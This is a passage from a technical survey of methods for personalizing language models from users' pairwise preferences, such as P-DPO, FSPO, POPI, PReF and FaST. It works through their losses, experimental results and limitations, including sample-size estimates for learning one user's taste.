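Another way to share is to have a network produce each user's adapter. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes P2P, a hypernetwork (a network that outputs the weights of another) that turns a user's profile or history into an adapter. A new user's adapter then requires no separate training. In Sui and colleagues' tests, P2P reached 52.1% on movie tags, well below separately trained adapters, but slightly beat them at sorting news.

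*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) applies the idea to models that run on a user's device. During training, the hypernetwork produces an adapter from one batch of a person's examples, and the adapter is then tested on a separate batch from the same person using the ordinary SFT loss. A developer could instead fill the second batch with preference pairs and use the DPO loss.

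### P-DPO and user embeddings

Li and colleagues' method, P-DPO, trains one model for all users and gives it an extra input for each user. A language model first converts each token of the prompt into a vector, which has 4,096 numbers in a model like Llama 3 8B. P-DPO puts ten more vectors, which form the user embedding, in front of the prompt's vectors. Training adjusts the numbers in the user embedding directly, so its vectors don't have to correspond to any words.

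The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{P-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l, u)}\Big[\alpha \log \sigma(m_u) + (1 - \alpha)\log \sigma(m_0)\Big]$$

$$m_u = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $m_u$ is the margin when the model receives user $u$'s embedding, and $m_0$ is the margin for the same pair with a generic embedding. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between the two. The derivation of DPO still works because both answers in a pair share a user as well as a prompt, so the partition function cancels.

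Suppose the email user is one of the three raters who like short answers, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Everyone's choices train the generic embedding, so the vote share sets its margin. For her pairs, $m_0 = -0.85$, with a loss of 1.20. Only her own choices train her personal part, so $m_u$ can rise to 3, with a loss of 0.05. The total loss for one of her pairs is 0.63. It can't fall much further because the other seven raters' choices keep $m_0$ negative, but she still gets the answers she likes.

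Li and colleagues test two ways of building the embeddings. With individual offsets, user $u$'s embedding is

$$e_u = e_0 + o_u$$

where $e_0$ is the generic embedding and $o_u$ is that user's departure from it. Tastes that everyone shares, such as a liking for correct answers, can go into $e_0$. An embedding of ten vectors has 40,960 numbers, which take 82 KB, about a hundredth of the adapter above.

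With shared clusters, the embedding is a weighted mixture of $K$ embeddings that all users have in common:

$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, v_k$$

If $K$ is 10, the software stores only ten weights per user, or 20 bytes. The email user's weight might be mostly on one cluster, with a little on another. The clusters have no names and may not correspond to traits a person would recognize, such as bluntness.

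Someone who joins after training gets the generic embedding, which makes the model behave much like pooled DPO. In the test with simulated raters, P-DPO with individual offsets predicted 55.3% of the choices of raters it hadn't trained on, and pooled DPO predicted 55.4%. A developer could freeze the model and the clusters and fit only the newcomer's ten weights, which might require only a few of her choices. But the weights can't capture her taste if it isn't a mixture of the existing clusters.

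### Simulated raters and empty answers

For the test with simulated raters, Li and colleagues used pairs of Reddit summaries from the ten people who had labeled the most pairs. They replaced the real labels so that seven raters always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. This gave about 2,300 comparisons per rater.

| Method | Majority's choices predicted | Minority's choices predicted |
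|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| P-DPO, individual offsets | 89.3% | 94.4% |
| P-DPO, offsets, one vector instead of ten | 85.9% | 94.2% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| P-DPO, two clusters | 82.3% | 51.2% |

A single vector was almost enough. The result for two clusters is odd because the raters had only two tastes, which two clusters should be able to represent. Li and colleagues suggest that more clusters make the model more flexible. They also report that the two-cluster version learned much more slowly, so the problem may be in training rather than in what two clusters can represent.

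Removing the generic half of the loss ($\alpha = 1$) raised accuracy for the ten raters from 91.0% to 93.5%. Accuracy for new raters fluctuated widely during training but ended up about the same.

When the model itself had to summarize 50 test posts for the three raters who preferred shorter summaries, it produced only the end-of-text token, so every summary was empty.

Li and colleagues count an empty summary as the optimum for a rater who always picks the shorter one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that certainty requires an infinite gap between the scores of any two summaries of different lengths, so the best summary is the shortest possible. The training data contained no empty summaries, so they credit the language model with extrapolating correctly when it produces one.

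The argument is valid for the simulated rule, but no real user would want the result. Someone who picks the shorter of two summaries every time still wants a summary. All the training pairs consisted of actual summaries, so they were equally consistent with always preferring shorter text and with preferring it only if it covers the post. The model learned the first preference. The email that reads only "Late." is a milder case of the same failure.

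This is more worrying for per-user training because even a beta of 0.5, well above the common value of 0.1, didn't keep the policy close enough to the reference model to prevent empty answers. The model also predicted 94% of these raters' choices on new pairs, so a developer who checked only that figure would have thought the training had worked.

The obvious remedy is to include comparisons in which the user prefers the longer answer. If the email user sees "Late." next to her blunt two-sentence email, she will pick the two-sentence email, and her choices will no longer suggest that shorter is always better. Real choices may include a few such comparisons by accident, but a program that shows her only competent drafts will rarely produce one.

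### Six profiles and 1,500 people

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues treated six preference profiles, in three opposed pairs, as users. GPT-4 had labeled between 8,200 and 9,400 comparisons for each. The P-DPO model, based on Tulu-7B, was given no descriptions of the profiles and had to learn them from the comparisons. GPT-4 then judged answers to 50 new instructions.

| Profile | P-DPO's win rate over pooled DPO | Over a prompt stating the true preference |
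|---|---|---|
| Elementary school level | 95.9% | 73.5% |
| PhD level | 86.7% | 74.4% |
| Concise | 100% | 90.5% |
| Very informative | 63.0% | 48.0% |
| Friendly and funny | 100% | 59.1% |
| Unfriendly | 100% | 76.0% |
| Mean | 90.9% | 70.2% |

The 91% is less impressive than it looks because each profile has an exact opposite, so pooling largely cancels the preferences out and pooled DPO learns little. "Very informative" is probably the exception because the model already writes that way without personalization.

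It is more surprising that P-DPO beat a prompt stating the true preference, because Li and colleagues regard that prompt as the standard P-DPO should aim for. This result mainly suggests that Tulu-7B was much worse than current models at following such instructions. P-DPO also had more than 8,000 comparisons per profile, far more than the email user will ever make.

The third experiment used PRISM, a dataset of real preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Both pooled DPO and P-DPO received each person's background and stated preferences as text, so any advantage for P-DPO had to come from the embeddings. GPT-4o role-played each person and compared the answers. The three versions of P-DPO beat pooled DPO 60% to 66% of the time, whether wins were counted by answer or by user.

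This is weak evidence. The test had only 76 samples from 20 users, so even the highest figure, 65.8%, has a margin of error of about 11 points. A tie also counted as a win for both models, so if a quarter of the comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly, each model would score 62.5%.

Half of the 20 users weren't in the training data. P-DPO used the generic embedding for them, so any advantage it had with these users couldn't come from information about their individual preferences. The published win rates combine both groups.

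A version of P-DPO without the text about each user won 51% of the comparisons on these 76 samples and 65% on a larger set of 256 turns from 70 users, which shows how unreliable a small sample can be. When real PRISM participants returned to try P-DPO for *PRISM-X*, it did only slightly better than pooled DPO.

### FSPO: learning to read a few pairs

A language model can also read a user's past choices in the prompt, but an untrained model may not make good use of them. Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO), which Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) present in *FSPO*, trains a model to do so. For each training step, the developer picks a user, puts a few of that user's pairs in the prompt, and computes the loss on another pair from the same user:

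$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{F,\,(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\ell\big(x, y_w, y_l \mid F\big)\Big]$$

$F$ is the handful of pairs in the prompt, and $\ell$ is either the DPO loss or the IPO loss. If $g$ is the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, the IPO loss is $(g - 1/(2\beta))^2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the IPO loss is lowest at $g = 5$ and rises as $g$ goes past it, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as $g$ grows.

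Suppose two users see the same pair of suggestions for a weekend, a museum visit with the children and a bar crawl, and choose differently. A model without $F$ can at best predict the share of users who prefer each suggestion. With $F$, the model can also use the fact that one of them chose a quiet birthday dinner over a yacht party. Training on enough users makes the model better at inferring preferences from choices in general, so it can do the same for users who weren't in its training data. Researchers call this meta-learning.

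When a user's preferences are stored as examples in the prompt, the software keeps only the pairs of answers and the user's choices between them. A new user gets personal answers immediately after making a few choices, with no change to the weights. But eight choices between two answers have only 2⁸, or 256, possible outcomes, so a fixed set of eight pairs can separate people into at most 256 types.

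The training requires many users with many choices each. Singh and colleagues used language models to create both the users and their choices, generating more than a million preferences in total. For their main task, Roleplay, they wrote 1,500 personas that varied in age, gender and region, and had a model answer everyday questions from several viewpoints. GPT-4o then chose between answers on each persona's behalf.

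A short persona often doesn't determine which answer the user would prefer. If it doesn't mention food, for example, GPT-4o might favor a vegan recipe in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. When the persona didn't settle the choice, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a line to the persona to justify it, so that later choices would be consistent. This lowered the entropy of the choices from 0.64 to 0.13 nats (a coin toss has 0.69). Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when the personas disagreed with each other too much. The resulting users are more consistent than real people, some of whom gave very different scores to identical answers in PRISM.

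An optional extra step has the model write a description of the user from the pairs before it answers. Training favors descriptions close to the true persona. GPT-4o compared each method's answers with those of the original Llama 3.2 3B:

| Method | Win rate on Roleplay |
|---|---|
| Pairs in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| SFT with pairs in the prompt | 62.8% |
| Pooled IPO, no pairs in the prompt | 72.4% |
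| FSPO with the DPO loss | 81.3% |
| FSPO with the IPO loss | 82.6% |
| FSPO with IPO and a written description | 90.3% |
| Prompt with the true persona, no training | 90.9% |

Pooled IPO has no information about the user, yet it beat the original model 72% of the time. So more than half of FSPO's lead over the original model may come from answers that suit everyone better, and about ten percentage points from personalization.

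Using the model's description of the user gave nearly the same win rates as using the true persona, but the published example is unconvincing. The true persona is a 53-year-old travel blogger who loves spontaneous adventures, van life and dark humor. The model described a thoughtful, empathetic nature lover who values personal growth, which could fit many people.

Singh and colleagues then tried FSPO on 50 people recruited online. Each person first made nine choices to provide the examples, then picked between a response from FSPO and one from another model for 11 further questions. They preferred FSPO to the original model 68.2% of the time and to an SFT model 72.3% of the time. The researchers matched the responses for length, formatting and the number of viewpoints.

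Real people judged answers meant for them, so the study is better evidence than any of the model-judged results. But it can't show that the nine choices mattered, because it had no pooled model trained on preferences, which might have won nearly as often, and nobody received answers based on a stranger's choices. The 72.3% also matches the figure in the first version of the paper (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), which had 25 participants, so that comparison may not have been repeated with all 50.

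The questions were about topics such as hobbies and travel because Singh and colleagues deliberately left out values. They did test FSPO on PRISM, where it correctly predicted 82.8% of the choices of people it hadn't trained on, compared with 61.7% for pooled IPO. That test measured how well the model predicts choices between existing answers, and a model that does this well may still write badly, as the empty summaries show.

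### POPI: replacing the pairs with a summary

Preference pairs take up a lot of room in the prompt. On ELIX, a task from Singh and colleagues in which the model explains science to people with different levels of education, four pairs add about 3,200 tokens to every request. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the pairs with a short summary. One model reads the user's pairs and writes the summary, and another reads the summary and answers. All users share both models.

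The loss is DPO's, except that the policy's prompt includes the summary and the reference model's doesn't. Gradients can't pass through sampled text, so Chen and colleagues train the summarizer with reinforcement learning. The summarizer writes eight summaries for a user, and each summary's reward is the negative of the loss on another of that user's preference pairs. GRPO then makes the summaries with higher rewards more probable. For the email user, "wants short, blunt emails" might give a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.20, while "values effective communication" gives a margin of 0.1 and a loss of 0.64. Training would favor the first summary because it helps predict her choices.

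Once the summarizer is ready, the developer can also train the answering model with the same loss. The table gives win rates over Llama 3.2 3B, as judged by GPT-4o. In Reviews, another task from Singh and colleagues, users differ in whether they prefer positive or negative reviews, and short or long ones.

| Method | Tokens added on ELIX | ELIX | Reviews | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the prompt, no training | 3,175 | 49.3% | 53.5% | 35.3% |
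| Summary from an untrained summarizer | 536 | 47.4% | 57.7% | 39.4% |
| POPI's summary, untrained answering model | 53 | 63.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% |
| Pairs in the prompt, DPO training | 3,175 | 56.1% | 89.5% | 38.7% |
| POPI's summary, DPO training | 53 | 64.0% | 88.1% | 70.1% |

The summaries on ELIX shrank to about 50 tokens, although the loss does not reward brevity. One summary specified "child-centric language and simple definitions", and another "technical accuracy and technical jargon". Their brevity wasn't what made them work, since when Chen and colleagues told an untrained summarizer to be brief, its summaries of 79 tokens won only 47.5% of comparisons.

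The row with pairs in the prompt and DPO training is essentially FSPO, but its 38.7% on Roleplay is far below the 82.6% that Singh and colleagues report. Chen and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples, while the full Roleplay set has over 360,000. The smaller training set can't fully explain the gap, because even the untrained model, with a user's pairs in the prompt, wins 63.2% on Roleplay in one paper and 35.3% in the other. Differences in the prompts or the judging must also have a large effect, so the table shows that POPI beat one version of FSPO but doesn't establish that it beats FSPO at its best.

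A summary also works with models that the developer can't train. Chen and colleagues gave POPI's summaries to eight other models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. On Reviews, the summaries beat the raw pairs with every model. On ELIX, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better with the raw pairs, which suggests that stronger models benefit less from a trained summarizer. A vague summary can be worse than none. On Roleplay, where the eight pairs covered unrelated topics, the summaries amounted to a few sentences about general interests, and Claude 4 Sonnet's answers with them won only 37.6% of comparisons with its ordinary answers.

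Results on AlignX, a dataset of forum discussions, also suggest that inferring tastes from a few choices is unreliable. DPO with users' demographic details in the prompt predicted 92.5% of their choices. When only their earlier choices were available, the same method predicted 56.0% and POPI 52.5%, barely better than chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some choices may contain too little information about the user.

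POPI's summaries stay readable partly because the summarizer and the answering model are trained in turn. When Chen and colleagues alternated repeatedly between training the two, the summaries grew to about 2,000 tokens. An untrained model given these summaries won only 17% of comparisons, so they were of little use to any model other than the one trained with them.

The user can read and edit a summary, unlike an adapter or an embedding. If the summary reads "wants short, blunt emails", the email user can add "except to my family". If it wrongly reads "puts career before family", she can delete that line before it affects any advice. However, anyone else who obtains the summary can also read it, including the company that provides the answering model. The summaries that Chen and colleagues inspected mostly described tastes in style and topic, but nothing in the training prevents a summary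 from mentioning her age or religion.

The designs also differ in what a company can reuse after it retires the base model. An adapter or a user embedding works only with the model it was trained for. A summary can move to another model, though the results on Roleplay show that it may not suit every model. The company can use the original pairs to train a new adapter, fit a new embedding or produce a new summary, so the software should keep them whichever design it uses, if the user agrees.

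## How many comparisons a user must give, and what a close fit costs

Suppose the email user picks the shorter of two drafts 70% of the time, while a colleague who doesn't care about length picks it half the time. To tell her apart from someone like him, a program has to show her about 47 pairs that differ only in length. This figure comes from the standard formula for testing whether a proportion differs from one half:

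$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}}{0.7 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 47$$

The 1.96 means that the program would wrongly find a preference, for short or for long drafts, in 5% of indifferent users. The 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real preference of this strength. She would have to pick the shorter draft at least 31 times out of 47 for the program to conclude that she prefers short drafts.

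A weaker preference requires far more pairs. Someone who picks the shorter draft 60% of the time needs 194 pairs, while someone who picks it 80% of the time needs 20. These figures also assume that users never click at random. If the email user does so one time in five, she picks the shorter draft 66% of the time instead of 70%, and needs 75 pairs instead of 47.

These figures are for one trait. Testing length, tone, greetings and hedging separately would take 188 pairs. Varying all four at random in every pair takes fewer pairs, because each choice then counts toward every trait. About 67 would be enough if the user still picks the shorter draft 70% of the time when the other traits vary too. That number allows for the stricter test needed because testing four traits gives four chances of a false alarm.

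A program can be useful with less certainty than this. If it followed the majority of her first five choices, it would have an 84% chance of correctly favoring short drafts, rising to 95% after fifteen choices. But it would also attribute a preference to her colleague, who has none.

Most people supply far fewer than 47 comparisons. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, dropped everyone with fewer than six conversations from PRISM, and the remaining 1,287 people had about six each. An early public set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, holds about 33,000 comparisons from 13,000 IP addresses, or two to three each. Hired raters supply more. In Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of choices between summaries of Reddit posts, Cai and colleagues found 40 raters with an average of 3,750 pairs each. The email user, judging one pair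 every working day, would need more than nine weeks to reach 47.

### A separate reward model for each user

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of predicting a person's choices, all built on Llama-2-7B. None of the methods used DPO or wrote answers, so the accuracy figures measure only how often a method ranked two existing answers as the user did.

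The simplest method was a general reward model with no further training. Two others trained either one reward model on everyone's pairs or a separate one for each user. Two more used a shared model and identified the user, one with an ID in the prompt and the other with a user embedding, trained with the reward-model version of P-DPO's loss. The last three used examples of the user's choices. Variational preference learning (VPL) compresses them into a vector, group preference optimization (GPO) trains a small extra network to process them, and a retrieval method puts the three most relevant ones in the prompt.

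Dong and colleagues first measured how much the users in each dataset disagree. They counted the pairs on which any user disagreed with the majority and the pairs on which at least 30% did. They also measured how often each user agreed with the majority, and classified anyone who agreed less than 50% of the time as a minority user.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any dissent | Pairs with at least 30% dissent | How often users side with the majority |
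|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 real raters | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

The P-SOUPS users have opposite tastes by design, for example in how much expertise an answer should assume. The Personal-LLM users are eight existing reward models, each treated as a person. Only the TL;DR raters are human, and they mostly agree with each other.

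The next table shows the share of choices that three of the methods predicted correctly with the smallest and largest training sets. The set sizes are apparently per user.

| Method | P-SOUPS, 1,000 pairs | P-SOUPS, 50,000 | TL;DR, 1,000 | TL;DR, 35,000 | Personal-LLM, 1,000 | Personal-LLM, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 50% | 49% | 59% | 64% | 68% | 74% |
| Separate model per user | 74% | 80% | 56% | 62% | 74% | 86% |
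| Shared model with user embeddings | 55% | 86% | 57% | 68% | 74% | 88% |

Separate models did well for the simulated users. On P-SOUPS, pooling was no better than a coin toss, because the users' opposite tastes canceled out. For the real raters, though, separate models did slightly worse than the pooled one, even with 35,000 pairs. (They did two points better when both started from a general reward model.)

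Dong and colleagues report that sharing data between users gave a gain of up to 6%, measured by comparing the user-embedding model with separate models on the largest training sets from P-SOUPS and TL;DR. With 1,000 pairs, the user-embedding model was 19 points behind on P-SOUPS and level or nearly level on the other datasets. Sharing therefore helped most when each user already had tens of thousands of pairs, whereas a service with sparse data needs it to help when each user has few. Sharing may have helped less with small training sets because the experiment had at most eight users.

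Averages also hide differences between users. One Personal-LLM user agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model correctly predicted 35% of this user's choices, the user-embedding model 57%, and a separate model 71%. GPO did best for this user, at 81%, but fell below 50% for two other users.

For new users, Dong and colleagues allowed only 30, 100 or 300 pairs each, again on Personal-LLM:

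| Method | 30 pairs | 100 pairs | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, no personal data | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Model of the most similar existing user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled model, trained further on the new user's pairs | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

A separate model with the full dataset reached 85%, so GPO nearly matched it with 30 pairs. Like FSPO, GPO learns from existing users how to infer a person's preferences from a few choices. Training the pooled model further is the closest of these methods to giving a newcomer an adapter, and it made the predictions slightly worse. GPO's result may overstate how well it predicts newcomers' choices. Personal-LLM can create extra users by blending its original reward models, and if the newcomers were such blends, GPO had already seen the preferences that were combined to make theirs.

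### The cost in safety and reasoning

A model that fits one user closely may get worse at things every user needs. To test this, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, trained it on each dataset, and ran it on RewardBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better. They call any loss a "personalization tax". Their abstract puts the safety loss at up to 20%, but their detailed results give a different picture:

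| Change in accuracy, in points | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, separate models | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| TL;DR, pooled | −5 | −1 | −1 |
| Personal-LLM, separate models | −4 | −1 | −2 |
| Personal-LLM, pooled | −9 | −9 | −5 |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | −10 | −7 | −20 |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | −22 | −26 | −31 |

With a separate model for each user, the only 20-point loss was in chat. Safety fell by at most 10 points and reasoning by at most 7. The pooled model lost more on every dataset, so "personalization tax" is a misleading name. Most of the loss came from training on these preferences at all, and separate models reduced it.

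The damage was small on TL;DR because training had little to change. The starting model already predicted 65% of the raters' choices, and the separate models also reached 65%. On P-SOUPS, the starting model predicted only 51%. A P-SOUPS user who wants simple explanations with little information will often pick answers that a general reward model scores as worse. Fitting that user means scoring thorough answers lower, and thoroughness probably matters in many of the RewardBench pairs. The damage was greater for the pooled model because its labels contradicted each other, so training kept changing its weights without teaching it a usable preference.

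Disagreement between users can't be the whole explanation, because TL;DR has more strongly disputed pairs than Personal-LLM (27% against 16%), yet training on it harmed the model less. It also seems to matter how far a user's taste is from what the starting model already tends to write. If so, the email user risks little by asking for short emails, while someone who dislikes warnings and caveats risks more.

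These results don't carry over directly to DPO, because a reward model has nothing like DPO's reference model to limit how far training moves it. Dong and colleagues also didn't test whether a personalized model writes more dangerous answers. A developer could check this by running the same safety tests before and after training a user's adapter.

### PReF: fitting a few weights per user

Fitting an entire model to one person takes many pairs because the model starts with no idea of how people's tastes tend to vary. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, get around this with PReF, which treats each person's taste as a mixture of a few scores that all users share:

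$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{i,j}\, \phi_j(x, y)$$

Each base function $\phi_j$ scores an answer, and the weight $\lambda_{i,j}$ describes how much user $i$ cares about that score. PReF learns the base functions from many users who have judged the same pairs. Nobody has to name the functions in advance, though GPT-4 later labeled some of them with descriptions such as "Informal vs. Formal". For a new user, PReF keeps the base functions fixed and learns only the six or eight weights, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

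PReF produces a reward model, not a model trained with DPO. In tests with simulated users, a separate reward model for one person needed more than 500 preference pairs from that person to reach full accuracy, and PReF matched such models with about 1/25 of the data.

The task is easier in the simulation than it would be with real people. Each simulated user has two traits from a list of seven opposed pairs, such as verbose or concise, which gives 84 possible users. Seven reliable yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities, so ten or twenty choices are plenty. A real person who picks the shorter draft 70% of the time is harder to identify.

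Shenfeld and colleagues also simulated users from the profiles of PRISM's 1,500 participants. With ten choices per user, PReF's answers beat unpersonalized ones 80.2% of the time, according to a model judge, compared with 61.9% for answers that followed instructions the participants had written themselves. But the simulated choices drew on each person's whole profile, so PReF had indirect access to more information than the written instructions contained.

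Finally, they tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer made 15 choices to set the weights and 15 more as a test, without knowing which were which. The volunteers preferred the personalized answer to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. Some preferred it almost always, and others were nearly indifferent. GPT-4o wrote the personalized answers by revising its own first answer in various styles, and the reward model picked the revision that best suited each person. The test didn't include revisions chosen for someone else, so some of the advantage may come from revision itself rather than personalization.

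### FaST: DPO with about fifty choices

Unlike PReF, FaST (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need other users' data. It is designed for fewer than 100 choices per person. Everyone answers the same questionnaire, in which each question comes with three or four possible answers. GPT-4o reads the questionnaire without anyone's choices and proposes 20 features on which the answers differ, such as humor. A small language model then scores every answer on each feature from 1 to 5, and the user's choices determine the weight of each feature.

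FaST uses the weighted scores as a personal reward model to train the model that writes the answers. The writing model produces several answers to each question, the reward model ranks them, and FaST trains the writing model on the ranking with either SFT or DPO. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. When the training step is DPO, this is called on-policy or online DPO.

Thonet and colleagues also ran plain DPO on each user's choices, so theirs is the most direct test here of how much data per-user DPO needs. All 18 users were simulated, with GPT-4o making their choices. Eight wanted explanations in a particular style (for example, child-friendly, concise and humorous) and made 50 choices each. The other ten were characters from the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, who each made 64 choices between possible actions. The table gives average win rates against the untrained Llama 3.2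 3B, according to a model judge.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen answers | 69.0% |
| Choices in the prompt, after which the model describes the user | 74.8% |
| DPO on the choices | 75.3% |
| FaST with SFT | 77.1% |
| FaST with online DPO | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o with the user's true description | 94.9% |

DPO evidently learned something about these users from about fifty choices, but it did no better than putting the same choices in the prompt, which needs no training. FaST's small lead over plain DPO came entirely from the game characters, where the online version won 82.1% against DPO's 74.9%. For explanation styles, plain DPO led, 75.8% to 73.4%. Perhaps DPO picks up a style directly from the text, while explicit features help more when the preference is about what to do.

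The features also let FaST produce answers that suit a user better than the options the user was given. Grog, a half-orc barbarian, likes to attack, but GPT-4o had written mostly civil options for him. FaST's actions for Grog beat the ones he had "chosen" 70.7% of the time, because the weights reflected his constant preference for the more aggressive option.

FaST still performed well with only 16 choices. Simulated users make this easier because GPT-4o consistently plays a strong, simple character. By the formula above, about seven pairs are enough to detect a preference that decides 95% of choices.

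### Choosing which pair to show

If a user will answer only fifteen questions, the program should avoid questions whose answers it can already predict. PReF chooses each pair to reduce the uncertainty in the user's weights as much as possible. Suppose there are two base functions, brevity and warmth, and the email user has already judged ten pairs that differ only in brevity. PReF keeps a running total of the information about each weight. If the penalty term contributes 1 to each total and each of the ten pairs adds about 0.2 to the brevity total, the totals are about 3 for brevity and 1 for warmth. The uncertainty about a new pair is one over the square root of the relevant total, which is about $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, for another brevity pair and 1 for a warmth pair. PReF therefore asks about warmth next.

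With simulated users, 15 pairs chosen this way made a reward model as accurate as more than 40 random pairs did.

*Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to online DPO. In its method, MPG-DPO, the model writes eight answers to each prompt. A smaller model scores answers on correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning, and the program learns to predict these scores. The user's past choices then narrow down how she might weigh the five qualities against each other.

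For example, suppose the email user once preferred a draft that was 2 points more concise and 1 point less complete. If $s$ is the weight she puts on conciseness and $c$ the weight on completeness, this implies that $2s \ge c$. Another time, she preferred a draft that was 3 points more complete and 1 point less concise, so $3c \ge s$. Now the model writes two drafts, one 3 points more concise and 1 point less complete than the other. Since $c$ is at most $2s$, she must prefer the more concise one, so there is no point in asking her. If one draft is instead 1 point more concise and 1 point less complete, the answer depends on whether $s$ or $c$ is larger, which her earlier choices don't determine. MPG-DPO looks for pairs like this second one. It also discards a new choice that contradicts all the earlier ones too strongly, assuming it was a mistake.

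Zhang and colleagues trained three models of about 7 billion weights with DPO. They gave every method the same number of comparisons but don't state it. The "user" was another language model, Kimi K3. On three benchmarks, MPG-DPO's win rates were 1.0 to 1.9 points higher than online DPO's with ordinary pairs. APL, an earlier method of selecting pairs, differed from online DPO by about a tenth of a point on one of those benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.

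A better scoring model raised MPG-DPO's lead with Qwen2.5-7B to between 2.7 and 3.5 points on the two general chat benchmarks. But the scoring model, Kimi K2.6, was an earlier model from the judge's family, so the two may simply have similar preferences. The experiment also doesn't show that the method can learn an unusual taste. Zhang and colleagues used three other language models as the user and got gains of 0.6 to 1.6 points, but none of these had a personal profile to follow.

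They also prove that, under certain assumptions, over time the share of questions that include an answer the program should have ruled out falls toward zero. The theorem doesn't establish how many questions the program needs to learn a user's taste.

### Borrowing from other users

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies a tutoring service that starts with no data. Students arrive one after another and ask 24 questions each. For each question, the program chooses two of six teaching styles, such as worked examples or a concise cheat sheet, and the student picks the better of the two answers. The paper's method, CODuel, learns only which of six fixed prompts to use and does not train a language model.

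After each session, CODuel updates its estimate of how students' tastes vary and uses it as the starting point for the next student. Puech and colleagues add up how far both displayed answers fall short of the student's favorite, then subtract the shortfall that is unavoidable because the program must show two different styles. Compared with showing random pairs, CODuel removed 44% to 48% of the remaining shortfall, while a version that learned about each student from scratch removed 27% to 30%. Sharing information across students helped more as more students finished, cutting the shortfall by about 15% in the first quarter of arrivals and 29% in the last.

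GPT-6 Luna simulated the students. Two of the researchers checked 204 of its choices, and each agreed with 73–74% of them. The two researchers agreed with each other on only 69.6%, although both had read the same description of the student.

CODuel also tries to pick informative pairs, but this improved the result by a statistically insignificant 0.5%, which is hard to reconcile with PReF's advantage of 15 pairs over 40. Part of the difference is probably that CODuel's result counts every bad answer it shows while learning, whereas PReF's measures only final accuracy.

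Sharing data between users can also hurt performance when a new user is unlike the earlier ones. CODuel stops using other students' data when it no longer helps predict choices. In a simulated population whose tastes had nothing in common, CODuel without this safeguard did 13% worse than learning from scratch.

In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) borrow more directly from existing users by setting a newcomer's embedding to a weighted average of the embeddings of those who seem to agree with her. Adding her therefore needs no training. With 8 or 16 pairs per user, they report better predictions than earlier personalized reward models. But their 10,000 simulated users belong to two or four groups, so the pairs only have to be enough to identify each user's group.

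Real raters provide a harder test. Cai and colleagues' meta reward modeling also gives each user a few weights on shared base functions, here only two. It trains the starting weights so that a single update on a new user's pairs improves predictions as much as possible, and it emphasizes users whose choices are hard to predict. The table gives the share of choices it predicted correctly for people it hadn't trained on. It fitted their weights using 50 pairs per person on TL;DR and half of each person's roughly six conversations on PRISM.

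| Reward model | PRISM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRe (weights on shared base functions, like PReF) | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta reward modeling, older starting model | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta reward modeling, newer starting model | 65.2% | 69.6% |

With real people, personalization improved predictions by one or two points. Part of that gain comes from the newer starting model, which the pooled version apparently didn't use. On PRISM, LoRe did worse than ignoring the user. The gains with real people are much smaller than those with simulated users, such as GPO's nine points from 30 pairs. They are also far below the 21-point advantage that FSPO reports on PRISM, so the two papers probably built their test pairs differently.

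Cai and colleagues emphasize that accuracy was only about 38%, below chance, for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users. Luck could produce a figure this low. If the model were 65% accurate for every user and each user had ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%.

### Stretching a few labels, and replacing old ones

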